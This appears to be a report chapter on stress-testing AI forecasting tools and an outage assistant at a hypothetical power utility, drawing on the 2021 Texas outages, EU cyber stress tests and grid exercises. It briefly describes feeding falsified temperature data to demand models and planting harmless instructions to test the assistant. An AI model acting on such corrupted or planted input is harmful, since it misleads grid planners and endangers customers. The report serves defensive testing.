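The fixed rule assumes that planners always follow the tool's advice. This is pessimistic, since an experienced planner might notice the error, but it shows how much harm the tool could do if nobody noticed.

A port, railway or airline would use a traffic simulator and measure ships at anchor, trains held or aircraft circling. Suppose false positions make six of a port's 20 daily arrivals seem due two and a half hours before they actually arrive. If planners hold a berth empty for each ship during that time, the port loses 15 berth-hours a day, or about 6 percent of capacity if it has ten berths. That loss may be harmless in a quiet month but cause a long queue in a busy one.

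### Choosing scenarios and setting severity

The dependency map lists what can fail. If it has 40 dependencies and each can be either missing or wrong, there are 80 single failures to test and 3,120 pairs of failures involving two different dependencies. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki lists running 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes among the intended uses of eGridGPT, the national laboratory's control-room assistant. At that speed, all 3,200 tests would take about 96 minutes, so computing time need not be an obstacle.

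Writing believable inputs takes much longer, so Regional Power should start with the entries shared by its forecast and its backup, and those where harm would begin before a substitute was ready.

| Degraded input | Test on the copy | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Remove the weather feed | The tool gives a warning or stops |
| Frozen | Repeat yesterday's demand readings | The screen shows the age of the data |
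| Biased | Raise every temperature by the same amount | A separate check finds the gap before 11:00 |
| Late | Deliver wind forecasts three hours late | The tool marks the forecast as provisional |
| Contradictory | Give two outage requests different dates for the same job | The assistant reports both dates |

Severity is harder to choose. The worst day in the company's own records is a reasonable start, but a crisis may be worse. The company can also raise the severity until customers lose power and then ask whether that level is believable. Banks call this a reverse stress test. With this method, nobody has to agree beforehand on how likely the scenario is.

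Regional Power schedules 750 MW above its forecast, and each degree of error in the temperature feed shifts that forecast by about 150 MW. Suppose the feed reads too warm, ordinary forecast error makes the forecast another 100 MW too low, and no imports are available.

| Other failure on the same evening | Feed error at which customers lose power |
|---|---|
| None | A little over 4 degrees |
| A 250 MW gas turbine has no fuel | 2.7 degrees |
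| The largest plant, 500 MW, fails | 1 degree |
| Both | None needed |

Testing one failure at a time would suggest that the company could tolerate an error of 4 degrees, but in a gas shortage it could not tolerate even 3 degrees.

### Decision loss

Average forecast error is a poor final measure because it treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. If the forecast is 800 MW too low at three in the morning, idle plants can usually cover the gap. The same error at the evening peak can cause a blackout, while a forecast that is 800 MW too high wastes money.

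Decision loss measures the consequences instead:

decision loss = cost of following the advice − cost of the best available action

Both costs are calculated from what actually happened in the scenario, so the best action is the one planners would have chosen with hindsight. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas used the same idea to study software that predicts costs and then picks a route or an investment portfolio. A route planner can mispredict the travel time on every road and still have no decision loss if it picks the fastest route.

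Suppose demand at Regional Power reaches its 10,000 MW peak on an evening when the temperature feed is 5 degrees too high. That error lowers the forecast by 700 MW, and ordinary forecast error lowers it by another 100 MW. The forecast is then 9,200 MW, or 8 percent too low, which leaves 800 MW of demand uncovered. The company has scheduled 750 MW of reserve, but a gas shortage has stopped the 250 MW turbine that provides part of it. The remaining 500 MW of reserve leaves a shortfall of 300 MW.

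If the shortfall lasts two hours, customers go without 600 MWh. At the $10,000 per MWh assumed earlier, that costs $6 million. Scheduling another 300 MW at $320 per megawatt per day would have cost $96,000 and prevented the shortfall. The decision loss is the difference, about $5.9 million.

The simple backup model uses temperatures from the national weather service, so the bad feed does not affect it. Suppose its forecast is 300 MW too low, which is its typical error. Planners using this model know it is less accurate, so they schedule 875 MW of reserve instead of 750 MW.

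| Forecast used | Forecast | Capacity left after the turbine stops | Shortfall | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 8 percent too low | 9,200 MW | 9,700 MW | 300 MW | $5,904,000 |
| Main, 8 percent too high | 10,800 MW | 11,300 MW | None | $416,000 |
| Simple backup | 9,700 MW | 10,325 MW | None | $104,000 |
| Perfect | 10,000 MW | 10,500 MW | None | $160,000 |

The two 8 percent errors lead to losses that differ by a factor of 14. The perfect forecast also has a loss, because some of the reserve turned out to be unnecessary. The backup does better than the perfect forecast only because its low forecast happened to offset its larger reserve. The company should therefore compare decision losses over many scenarios before ranking the models.

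The backup saves $5.8 million in this scenario but costs $40,000 more than the main forecast on an ordinary day. Using it every day would save money overall only if such evenings occurred more often than about once in 145 days. It makes more sense to use the main forecast normally and switch to the backup when a monitor finds a fault in the feed.

A different cause can make both models wrong. If the gas shortage leads thousands of households to plug in electric heaters, demand will be higher than past temperatures imply, and the backup may also forecast 9,200 MW. Even with its larger reserve, the company would be 175 MW short. A test that included only faulty weather data would make the backup look much safer than it is.

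### Texas in February 2021

A severe cold spell in Texas was a real test of conditions outside past experience. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021) reports that ERCOT ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died during the event, most from causes connected to the outages.

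Published demand figures for the event measure different things.

| Figure | MW |
|---|---|
| ERCOT's winter peak forecast for normal weather | 57,699 |
| ERCOT's winter peak forecast for extreme weather | 67,208 |
| Highest demand that ERCOT actually served, 14 February | 69,871 |
| Estimated demand on 15 February if nobody had been cut off | 76,819 |

Estimated full demand was about 14 percent above the extreme forecast, but the demand that ERCOT served was only 4 percent above it. FERC and NERC's table gives 2.9 percent for the second comparison, which does not match the megawatt figures beside it. Kroposki's slides show 69 GW as the "actual" winter peak, although that figure is what the grid supplied when it was about to run short. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview* (2021) gives 69,692 MW, from preliminary hourly data. Full demand is uncertain because nobody can meter the demand of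 customers who have no power, and another published estimate is as high as 82,000 MW.

An AI model trained on the recorded demand of 15 February would wrongly learn that Texans use less electricity in extreme cold, because the record omits what disconnected customers would have used. For the hours when customers were disconnected, engineers should replace recorded demand with estimates of what it would have been with everyone connected, or exclude those hours and note the gap.

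#### An accurate forecast on a disastrous day

Five days ahead, ERCOT's forecast of the 15 February peak was 9 percent too low, an error of nearly 6,900 MW. By the day before, the error had shrunk to 0.05 percent, or less than 40 MW. ERCOT's staff helped reduce it by using several forecasting models for different parts of the day instead of their usual one.

The power cuts happened anyway, because power plants froze or ran out of gas. An average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days. ERCOT's tools would have received an excellent score for day-ahead forecast error on one of the worst days in the history of the US grid. That score depends on the estimate of what demand would have been without the cuts. If demand would have peaked at 82,000 MW that day, the forecast was about 6 percent too low.

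The results of a stress test depend heavily on which failures it combines. ERCOT's seasonal study, for example, considered extreme demand, extreme plant outages and low wind, but never all three together.

| Conditions | Spare capacity |
|---|---|
| Extreme demand and extreme outages, as ERCOT studied | 1,352 MW |
| The same, with low wind | −3,927 MW |
| The same, with demand of 76,819 MW | −13,538 MW |

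FERC and NERC calculated the second row in a footnote, and the third can be calculated from their figures. ERCOT had all the numbers it needed for the second row before the winter began. For the third, it would also have had to imagine conditions beyond its extreme forecast, which was based on a history of mostly mild winters. Many Texan homes have electric heaters that use a lot of power only in severe cold, so a few very cold days can be more informative about peak demand than many mild ones. FERC and NERC recommend basing extreme scenarios on severely cold winters.

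In 2019, after an earlier cold spell, FERC and NERC staff had recommended that planners simulate more extreme conditions and the loss of whole power plants. Even after the disaster, ERCOT's most extreme demand scenario was still too low. S&P Global (2021) reported that it was 72,772 MW for the following winter, about 4,000 MW below the demand estimate for the winter that had just passed.

Regional Power can use the Texas cold spell in two ways. A supplier that has Texas data can train a copy of its model only on data from before February 2021, then run it with that month's weather. The company can also apply the 14 percent Texas forecast error to its own extreme forecast. If that forecast is 10,000 MW, demand would be about 11,400 MW, some 650 MW more than the company would have scheduled with its usual reserve. This estimate is rough, because homes in its region may be heated differently.

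### Experiments with AI tools

Several experiments have traced how an AI tool's output affects a simulated grid. In 2017 Priya Donti, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter trained neural networks to forecast hourly demand using data from PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States. In their simulated scheduling problem, each unit of shortage cost 100 times as much as a unit of surplus. A network trained to reduce the cost of the schedule made larger forecast errors than one trained for accuracy, but its schedules performed about 39 percent better. This supports testing tools by the cost of the decisions based on their output, although the result depends on how much worse a shortage is than a surplus.

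In 2019, Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang altered only the temperature forecasts fed into several demand-forecasting models, then simulated how the grid would operate. The false forecasts could raise costs and force power cuts, even though the simulated attacker knew nothing about the model or the grid. This makes Regional Power's bad-feed scenario more plausible.

In 2020, RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, organised a competition to test AI agents under extreme physical conditions. The agents had to keep a simulated grid working for days at a time while a simulated opponent disconnected lines. No agent kept the grid working in every scenario. The agents controlled the grid directly, so the competition did not test whether they would give good advice, but an operator could use the same kind of simulator to test recommendations.

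The 2026 experiments on false grid data and altered demand records described earlier mostly measured how well software detected or repaired the data, and did not measure how many customers would have lost power. For language-model assistants, even the testing method is unsettled. Kroposki ends a presentation promoting eGridGPT by asking how to validate AI's performance and make sure it is trustworthy.

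### ENISA's method and the EU energy tests

Regulators use "stress test" to mean a test of an organisation rather than a trial on an isolated copy. The *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a targeted assessment of whether an organisation can withstand and recover from a serious incident. An authority sets the scope, designs and runs the test, analyses the results and follows up on the gaps. Most such tests are questionnaires that each organisation completes on its own.

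ENISA builds severity in levels. In its hospital example, the first level begins with a malicious email. Staff say which measures would stop it, and the next question assumes that those measures have failed. By the third level, the attacker is trying to reach medical devices. Regional Power could copy this structure:

- **Level 1:** The weather feed is wrong. What would detect it?
- **Level 2:** Nothing detects it until 17:00. Which plants can still start?
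- **Level 3:** The turbine has no fuel and the neighbours have no power to sell. Which customers lose supply first?

ENISA suggests measuring the time to detect a problem and the time to recover, both of which can easily be included in the company's time to substitute. Staff's answers describe what they believe would happen, but the simulator can check some of them, such as whether the plants that could start at 17:00 would produce enough power.

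In 2024, the European Central Bank tested 109 banks on a scenario in which all preventive measures had failed and an attacker had compromised their main system. It also required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery of their computer systems and provide evidence that it had worked. An energy regulator could similarly send every operator a questionnaire and require a quarter of them to run a simulation.

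#### The energy-sector tests

The Council of the EU's *Union-wide coordinated approach to strengthen the resilience of critical infrastructure* (2023) identified energy as the sector that could benefit most from stress tests, because disruption there affects the whole Union. It left the tests to member states, which were to encourage operators to take part. According to ENISA, the coordinated test focused on physical threats.

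Belgium added cyberattacks in its 2024 version, which used three scenarios:

| Scenario | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A | A low threat, mostly physical, such as an attack with small firearms |
| B | Sabotage and stronger cyberattacks, with spare parts running short |
| C | Geopolitical instability, coordinated physical and cyber attacks, failing communications, energy shortages and widespread unrest |

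Operators answered open questions on preparedness, incident response and recovery, and officials turned the answers into an average resilience score for each company. Averages make companies easier to compare but can hide a serious weakness in one area. A company that scored 9 for preparedness, 9 for response and 0 for recovery would average 6, the same as one that scored 6 on all three.

The Belgian authority concluded that repairs and fresh supplies are vital in extreme scenarios, and that countries and sectors need to examine their dependence on one another more closely. It also found that some operators were reluctant to share detailed security plans. Similarly, ENISA recognises that fear of penalties may keep companies from testing themselves fully when tests are compulsory. Companies may be more candid in voluntary tests, but they may also decline to take part or ignore the recommendations.

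Outsiders can learn little from the EU-wide results. The European Commission presented its findings in May 2024 in a document with restricted circulation, according to the Austrian parliament's record of the Commission's *Presentation by the Commission of the final assessment of 2023 Stress Test* (2024). Secrecy protects operators from attackers, but it also keeps untested companies from learning which scenarios caused trouble.

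In a separate review, the European Commission found that the risk scenarios in most national plans were too superficial to show their concrete effects, and that the plans lacked figures for how a gas crisis would affect electricity. Regional Power's turbine scenario needs such figures. The European Commission's *Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity* explains that the EU's 2024 network code on cybersecurity requires recurring risk assessments for cross-border electricity. However, an assessment can list a risk without anyone simulating it.

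### Where simulation can mislead

#### Shared assumptions

A simulator can repeat the mistakes of the tool it is testing. If both calculate demand from temperature in the same way, the simulated demand will match the tool's forecast, and the tool will pass even if the calculation is wrong. The risk is greatest with assistants such as eGridGPT, which runs studies on a digital twin, a detailed software copy of the grid, before it makes a recommendation. Testing its advice on the same twin would not reveal an error in the twin.

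The Texas power cuts show how much a reasonable simulator could have missed. Some of the cuts hit gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the gas supply to power plants. A model of the electricity grid alone would have treated those cuts as a way to stabilise the grid, with no effect on fuel. Also, 81 percent of the generating units that failed did so above their stated minimum design temperature. A simulator that used those minimums would have shown these units still running.

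Regional Power can reduce this risk by replaying real disasters and having a different team build the simulator. It should also vary the assumptions that matter most. If one more frozen plant turns a safe result into a blackout, the company should not count the scenario as a pass.

#### Invented probabilities and prices

Comparing a costly precaution with a rare disaster requires an estimate of how often the disaster will happen. FERC and NERC cite analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who valued the electricity that Texans went without in 2021 at $4.3 billion. Assuming one such event every ten years, they judged that spending up to $430 million a year on prevention would be worthwhile. With one event every 30 years, the limit would be about $143 million. The physical result is the same in both cases, so reporting the break-even frequency is more informative, as with the one day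 in 145 for the backup model.

The price of lost power is uncertain too. The Dallas analysts' total works out to roughly $4,400 per MWh, less than half of Regional Power's $10,000. At the lower price, the main forecast's decision loss falls from $5.9 million to about $2.5 million, still 24 times the backup's. The backup is therefore the better choice at either price in this scenario. Neither price accounts for deaths, so a test report should also state how many homes and hospitals lost power and for how long.

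#### Crises that nobody imagined

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that designers build AI for uncertainty that statistics can represent, while crises bring cascading failures and surprises that no model covers. They don't test this experimentally, but ERCOT's missing scenario fits their argument well. The same objection applies to stress tests, because people write the scenarios and usually base them on the last disaster.

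More scenarios can't remove this limit, though someone outside the planning team may think of different ones. Regional Power can also run a test that specifies no cause. At a random hour, the simulation makes the main forecast useless, and a second run does the same to the backup. The company then measures how long the remaining methods can maintain the power supply. The result would apply equally to a cyberattack, a sanctions order or something nobody has thought of yet.

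## Including AI tools in crisis exercises

A simulation can show Regional Power what a bad forecast would cost, but not how its planners would handle it. A crisis exercise, in which people respond to a simulated emergency, can show whether they would notice the error, phone the right people and agree on who may switch the tool off.

### Discussion and operational exercises

In a discussion exercise, usually called a tabletop, participants hear how an emergency unfolds and explain what they would do. Tabletops are cheap to run and good at exposing disagreements. If the head of planning and the shift supervisor each think the other has to approve a switch-off, an hour's discussion will probably reveal it. But discussion can't confirm an engineer's claim that the local copy takes 20 minutes to start.

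In an operational exercise, people carry out their tasks, usually in a simulated emergency. This shows how long each step takes and whether the backup works. In CISA's Cyber Storm VIII exercise in March 2022, more than 2,000 participants practised their response plans for a large cyberattack on US infrastructure (CISA, 2023).

Some operational exercises include real hacking. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes one with more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations. According to Janes, they spent three days defending systems such as power grids and 5G networks against attacks in real time. A company that protects its computers well may still be poor at noticing a wrong forecast on a computer that hasn't been compromised, because that takes a different skill.

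### What the major exercises tested

| Exercise | Format and participants | Scenario | Was an AI decision tool corrupted or lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, December 2024 | Classified tabletop; over 200 people from 70 organisations | Cyber conflict lasting weeks to months | Public summary mentions none; full report is restricted |
| GridEx VIII, November 2025 | Two days of operational play and an executive tabletop; over 370 organisations | Cyber and physical attacks, including drones | Public accounts mention none; a utility could have added one |
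| Bydgoszcz, 2026 | Three days; NATO teams against Ukrainian specialists | Blackout, flood and banking failure, with AI-generated propaganda | None reported; AI was the attackers' tool |
| CISA, 2024 | Two tabletops; more than 50 AI experts at the first | Security incidents involving AI systems | An AI system was involved, but CISA does not identify it as a decision tool |

#### MITRE's prolonged cyber conflict

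According to SANS, MITRE's exercise brought together government agencies and pipeline, electricity, IT, communications and rail companies from five metropolitan areas. MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* quotes one participant as saying, "We were prepared for a cyber attack, not a cyber war." Many organisations had planned for a single incident and counted on help from neighbours, who might be in trouble too. They also overestimated their backup communications. That matters for Regional Power, because several of its fallbacks depend on a working telephone.

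MITRE recommends training staff to work manually or disconnected in case automated systems are compromised. This training would help staff cope with losing an AI tool, but the recommendation does not show that the exercise included such a tool.

#### GridEx VIII

NERC's information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC, holds the GridEx exercise every two years. The eighth took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, and executives held a tabletop exercise the next day. The American Public Power Association reports that participation rose 48 percent from 2023. SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) puts the total at 378 organisations and more than 28,000 people.

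The GridEx VIII scenario included a sporting event and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). Utility Dive reports that in one part, drones targeted a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. Participants also faced telecoms disruption and had to cut off some customers, according to SkySafe, which sells drone detection.

ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists three recommendations from NERC's report: clearer government advice on drones, a shared understanding with military bases of the power they need, and better communication between grid coordinators and the electricity industry's crisis council. None concerns AI. However, the American Public Power Association says participants in the previous GridEx adapted the core scenario to their own systems. A utility could therefore have tested a corrupted forecast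 without this appearing in the public report.

#### The NATO-Ukraine exercise in Bydgoszcz

FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) describes an exercise by NATO and Ukraine's joint training centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, set in the fictional country of Perantsa and its hostile neighbour, Karti. Ukrainian specialists played the attackers. They simulated a blackout, a flood and a banking failure while spreading AI-generated messages to undermine trust in the government. The NATO teams won two of the three scenarios.

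The result is probably better evidence about public communication than about keeping the power on. The Financial Times article *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* describes a test of how governments respond to online propaganda, and *Ukraine nearly routed NATO team in cyberwar simulation based on Russian scenario* reports that disinformation experts ran the scenarios. FDD, a Washington think tank, instead presents the result as a successful defence of infrastructure. A German officer who observed the teams said that government ministries often work beside each other but not together.

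Propaganda can make a forecast wrong even if no one has tampered with it. If a false post announced a blackout at 18:00, thousands of households might turn up their heating beforehand, pushing demand above the forecast.

Another NATO-linked exercise used AI without simulating its failure. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that in November 2026, Crossed Swords introduced AI agents into training for offensive cyber operations.

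#### CISA's AI incident exercises

CISA's two exercises come closest to testing the failure of an AI tool. CISA says the first lasted four hours and took place at a Microsoft office in Virginia in June 2024. The second tested a draft guide to sharing information about AI incidents. According to the finished guide, which CISA published in January 2025, the second exercise involved an incident in the financial sector. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes participants in the series as AI companies and infrastructure organisations that are adding AI to their operations.

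Both exercises mainly examined how companies and governments would work together once they knew that an AI system had a problem. Regional Power also needs to test whether anyone would notice the problem.

### A 72-hour exercise for Regional Power

Regional Power could set its exercise in a cold week in January, from Monday at 08:00 to Thursday at 08:00. Each 12-hour shift has two planners, an outage coordinator and a supervisor, who work on a simulator. A controller releases the injects (the planned events and messages), and an evaluator records what participants do and when. Running the exercise through the night shows whether staff on one shift tell the next about any doubts they have raised.

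| Time | Inject | Evidence available | Decision tested | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:00 | Supplier A warns that an intruder has reached one of its data partners | The email; a dependency map showing that Supplier B uses the same partner | Should planners keep using the forecast? | Confirm the warning by phone, keep the forecast, check it more often |
| Mon 18:00 | Demand runs 400 MW below forecast | A government appeal to save gas; normal test results; calls to large customers | Is the tool compromised? | Keep the tool and correct its output using actual demand |
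| Tue 06:00 | The forecast is 300 MW too low because the weather feed is 2 degrees too warm | The company's thermometers; two runs of the simple model that disagree | Which forecast should planners use? | Switch to the simple model with public weather data and start the slow plant by 11:00 |
| Tue 22:00 | The cloud host fails | An old forecast still on screen; a monitor alert; errors from the outage assistant | What has stopped working? | Mark the forecast as out of date; read safety-related requests by hand and postpone the least urgent |
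| Wed 09:00 | One agency tells the company to disconnect; another asks it to keep sharing grid data | An email, a call from an unknown number, a printed contact list and the isolation plan | Which instruction is genuine, and who decides? | Call both agencies on known numbers and follow the agreed isolation triggers |
| Wed 12:00 | Isolation begins | No live readings in the planning office; working phones; a paper plan | Can staff schedule plants and protect vital customers? | Get readings by phone, keep extra reserve, check that nobody reconnects the networks |
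| Thu 02:00 | The suppliers announce that everything is repaired | Their messages; a new model version; two days of false temperatures in the archive | Should planners turn the forecast back on? | Test it first, and keep the false data out of retraining |

On Monday morning, switching off the forecast would be an overreaction. If one in 50 such warnings precedes a bad forecast, the chance of a problem is 2 percent, which is below the 4 percent at which restricting the forecast becomes worthwhile under the costs assumed earlier.

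Monday evening's inject is a decoy, because demand has really changed and nobody has tampered with the tool. It also makes Tuesday's fault harder to spot. Planners who have just seen households save energy may attribute a low forecast to the same appeal.

The second trap in Tuesday's scenario is that the local copy of the forecast uses Supplier B, which also depends on the compromised partner, Supplier C. A team could switch to the copy within minutes and record an excellent time while still using the false temperatures. Evaluators should therefore check what data the substitute uses before they stop timing.

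If the team misses the 11:00 deadline, the controller should let the simulated evening continue, including the loss of the largest plant. At 20:00 the controller explains the fault to any team that has not found it, because the remaining injects would otherwise make little sense.

The two government messages on Wednesday need not conflict. Under the staged isolation plan described earlier, Regional Power can disconnect its OT from offices, suppliers and the internet while keeping its links to neighbouring grid operators. Staff still have to authenticate both messages, since MITRE warns that deepfakes could imitate officials. Someone playing each agency should answer the number on the contact list, so that participants who call to verify a message are not penalised for doing so.

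### Scoring the response

| Measure | How to record it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to suspect the tool | From the arrival of the bad forecast to the first recorded doubt | At most 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Time to switch | From that doubt to a sound substitute in use | At most 50 minutes |
| Unnecessary switch-offs | Times that staff disable a tool with nothing wrong with it | None |
| Service maintained | Energy not supplied, and vital customers cut off | No vital customer loses power |
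| Time to restore trust | From the repair to normal use without extra reserve | As soon as the tool has passed its checks, and no earlier |

The two time limits divide up the five-hour time to harm in the dependency map, leaving 50 minutes to decide, switch and check.

Counting unnecessary switch-offs prevents a team from earning a perfect score by disabling everything at the first sign of trouble. However, one decoy is too few to show whether a team tends to overreact. A team that wrongly switches off a sound tool one time in five has an 80 percent chance of passing one decoy, and still a 41 percent chance of passing four. Regional Power should combine the results of several exercises before concluding that its staff rarely overreact.

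A percentage is a poor way to report service. If demand averages 8,000 MW, customers need 576,000 MWh over the three days. The $5 million power cut described earlier would leave only 500 MWh unserved, so the company could report that it had maintained 99.9 percent of service even if a hospital was among the customers cut off.

Participants in an exercise know that something will go wrong, so they probably suspect the tool sooner than they would during normal work. The company can get a more realistic estimate of how long suspicion takes by telling planners that a fault will appear on a training screen sometime in the next three months.

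### Restoring trust in the tool

When a supplier says it has corrected a fault, Regional Power should confirm the cause, compare the model with the version record and run its fixed test cases. A new version also has to pass the test on past winters. If the false temperatures have already been used in training, the company should go back to an earlier model.

The company can then use the forecast more as the evidence improves. Suppose a sound tool passes every check, and there is a 50 percent chance that something is still wrong after the repair.

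| Evidence so far | Chance that a fault remains | Use of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier reports a repair | 50% | Off |
| Model and fixed test cases pass, a check that misses one fault in five | 17% | On, with extra plants scheduled |
| A week of weather data matches the company's thermometers, a check that also misses one fault in five | 3.8% | Normal |

Each passed check cuts the odds of a remaining fault to a fifth, from 1:1 to 1:5 after the first check and 1:25 after the second. The corresponding probabilities, about 17 percent and 3.8 percent, fall below the 25 percent threshold for switching off the forecast and the 4 percent threshold for restricting it. As with double alarms, the calculation is valid only if the checks are independent.

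The second check takes longer than the exercise, so at 05:00 on Thursday the controller can give participants a week of invented results and ask what they would do.

People may distrust a tool long after it has passed its checks. If planners keep scheduling extra plants, this costs $15,000 a day. The supervisor should explain what failed, what engineers changed and which tests the tool has passed, and then check whether overrides return to their usual rate of one day in ten. Coordinators could test the outage assistant by rerunning the old requests with known conflicts and a few harmless planted instructions.

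### Suppliers, agencies and neighbours

Suppliers should answer from their normal support desks, because the company needs to know how long a real reply takes. Getting them to take part can be hard. According to Daily Energy Insider, NERC judged that the 2019 GridEx V exercise fully met six of its seven objectives and fell short only on supply-chain participation. Regional Power could write one exercise a year into its supplier contracts.

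The cloud host's representative should act as though many other customers are calling at the same time. Based on a tabletop exercise about a state-backed attack, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law recommended addressing the concentration of IT among a few suppliers. An exercise in which the host's support desk serves only Regional Power would hide that problem.

Neighbouring utilities should bring their own forecasts and plant schedules to the exercise. If they also depend on Supplier C, they will be short of power on Tuesday evening and have none to export.

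Government officials are the best people to play their own agencies, but a small company may not be able to get them. Employees from another department can fill in if they follow the agencies' published procedures. The players should work from separate rooms, because coordination problems are easy to miss when everyone sits together. In the Bydgoszcz exercise, some participants joined from their home countries and had difficulty coordinating across time zones.

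The full exercise takes 36 working days of staff time, with six people on each of six shifts, excluding preparation. A small utility could start with a half-day tabletop on the first three injects. Graham, in *GridEx VIII*, describes GridEx-in-a-Box, a free-standing package with two short scenarios from which utilities can select injects. Many North American utilities must test their cyber incident plans every 15 or 36 months, depending on the standard, and could add a wrong forecast to one of those required exercises. GridEx IX follows in 2027, and registration was open by October 2026 (Gate 15, 2026).

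### Keeping live systems safe

In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a real missile warning to phones across the state during a drill. The recorded drill message included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

Regional Power can reduce the risk of a similar mistake by separating the exercise from real operations:

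- A different crew runs the real grid and takes no part.
- Participants use a simulator with no connection to live equipment, and separate accounts that cannot send real instructions.
- Every message begins and ends with the word "exercise", and nobody writes "this is not a drill" into a script.
- Anyone can stop the exercise with an agreed phrase, and the controller cancels it if real reserves run low.
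- Afterwards, engineers delete the exercise accounts and check that no invented data has reached the live archive.

The company also needs to test, separately, whether its real networks can operate in isolation. It should start by disconnecting one link on a quiet day, with an engineer ready to reconnect it. Once the tests of individual links succeed, it can build up to the combined test that the isolation guidance recommends.

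### Whether exercises lead to improvement

Critics say that exercises are staged and that organisations ignore the lessons. The first criticism is partly justified. Organisers choose the scenario, participants know it will end on time, and a company that invites its regulator has a reason to avoid embarrassing failures. The objectives can also be undemanding. The objectives that GridEx V met included practising response plans, involving senior leaders and gathering lessons. A well-attended exercise can achieve all of these, however badly the participants perform.

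The better evidence for exercises concerns the debriefs afterwards, in which people review their own performance. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 sets of results and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 percent on average compared with control groups. The studies covered many kinds of work and did not test AI tools in control rooms, but they are a good reason to reserve time for a proper discussion after each exercise.

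Evidence on large emergency exercises is weaker. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises. Participants commonly reported knowing more and feeling better prepared, but few studies examined whether they later did better in a real emergency.

The record on completing corrective actions after exercises is mixed at best. In 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic and produced 22 recommendations. The government had completed only eight of them by June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

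GridEx's communications findings suggest that some problems persist. In GridEx VI in 2021, participants found that communications were "severely strained" and that this could essentially halt grid restoration, according to HSToday. The 2023 exercise led to recommendations on sending data between control centres and keeping voice links working, and the 2025 exercise led to one on communication between grid coordinators and the industry's crisis council. These findings concern different links, so their recurrence does not prove that utilities did nothing, but it does suggest that many other links can still fail after one is fixed.

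Organisers have acted on some lessons. Earlier GridEx reports recommended involving more small utilities and Canadian organisations, which organisers could do themselves. In 2025, participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70 percent, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (2025). Security Magazine also credits GridEx with stronger crisis communication procedures across the industry, but doesn't measure the improvement. Daily Energy Insider reported that Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told reporters after GridEx VII that lessons are useless unless people put them into practice. There seems to be no public figure for how many GridEx recommendations utilities have carried out.

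Regional Power can make its lessons harder to ignore by choosing the few that matter most, such as how long staff took to suspect that the weather feed was reading too warm, and giving each an owner, a budget and a date. The company should close an action only after a different shift has passed a short repeat of the inject, within three months if possible, and not just because the owner has written a new procedure. The repeat should use a different fault, such as temperatures that stop changing, because staff who have heard about the first exercise will already be checking for a feed that reads 2 degrees too warm.
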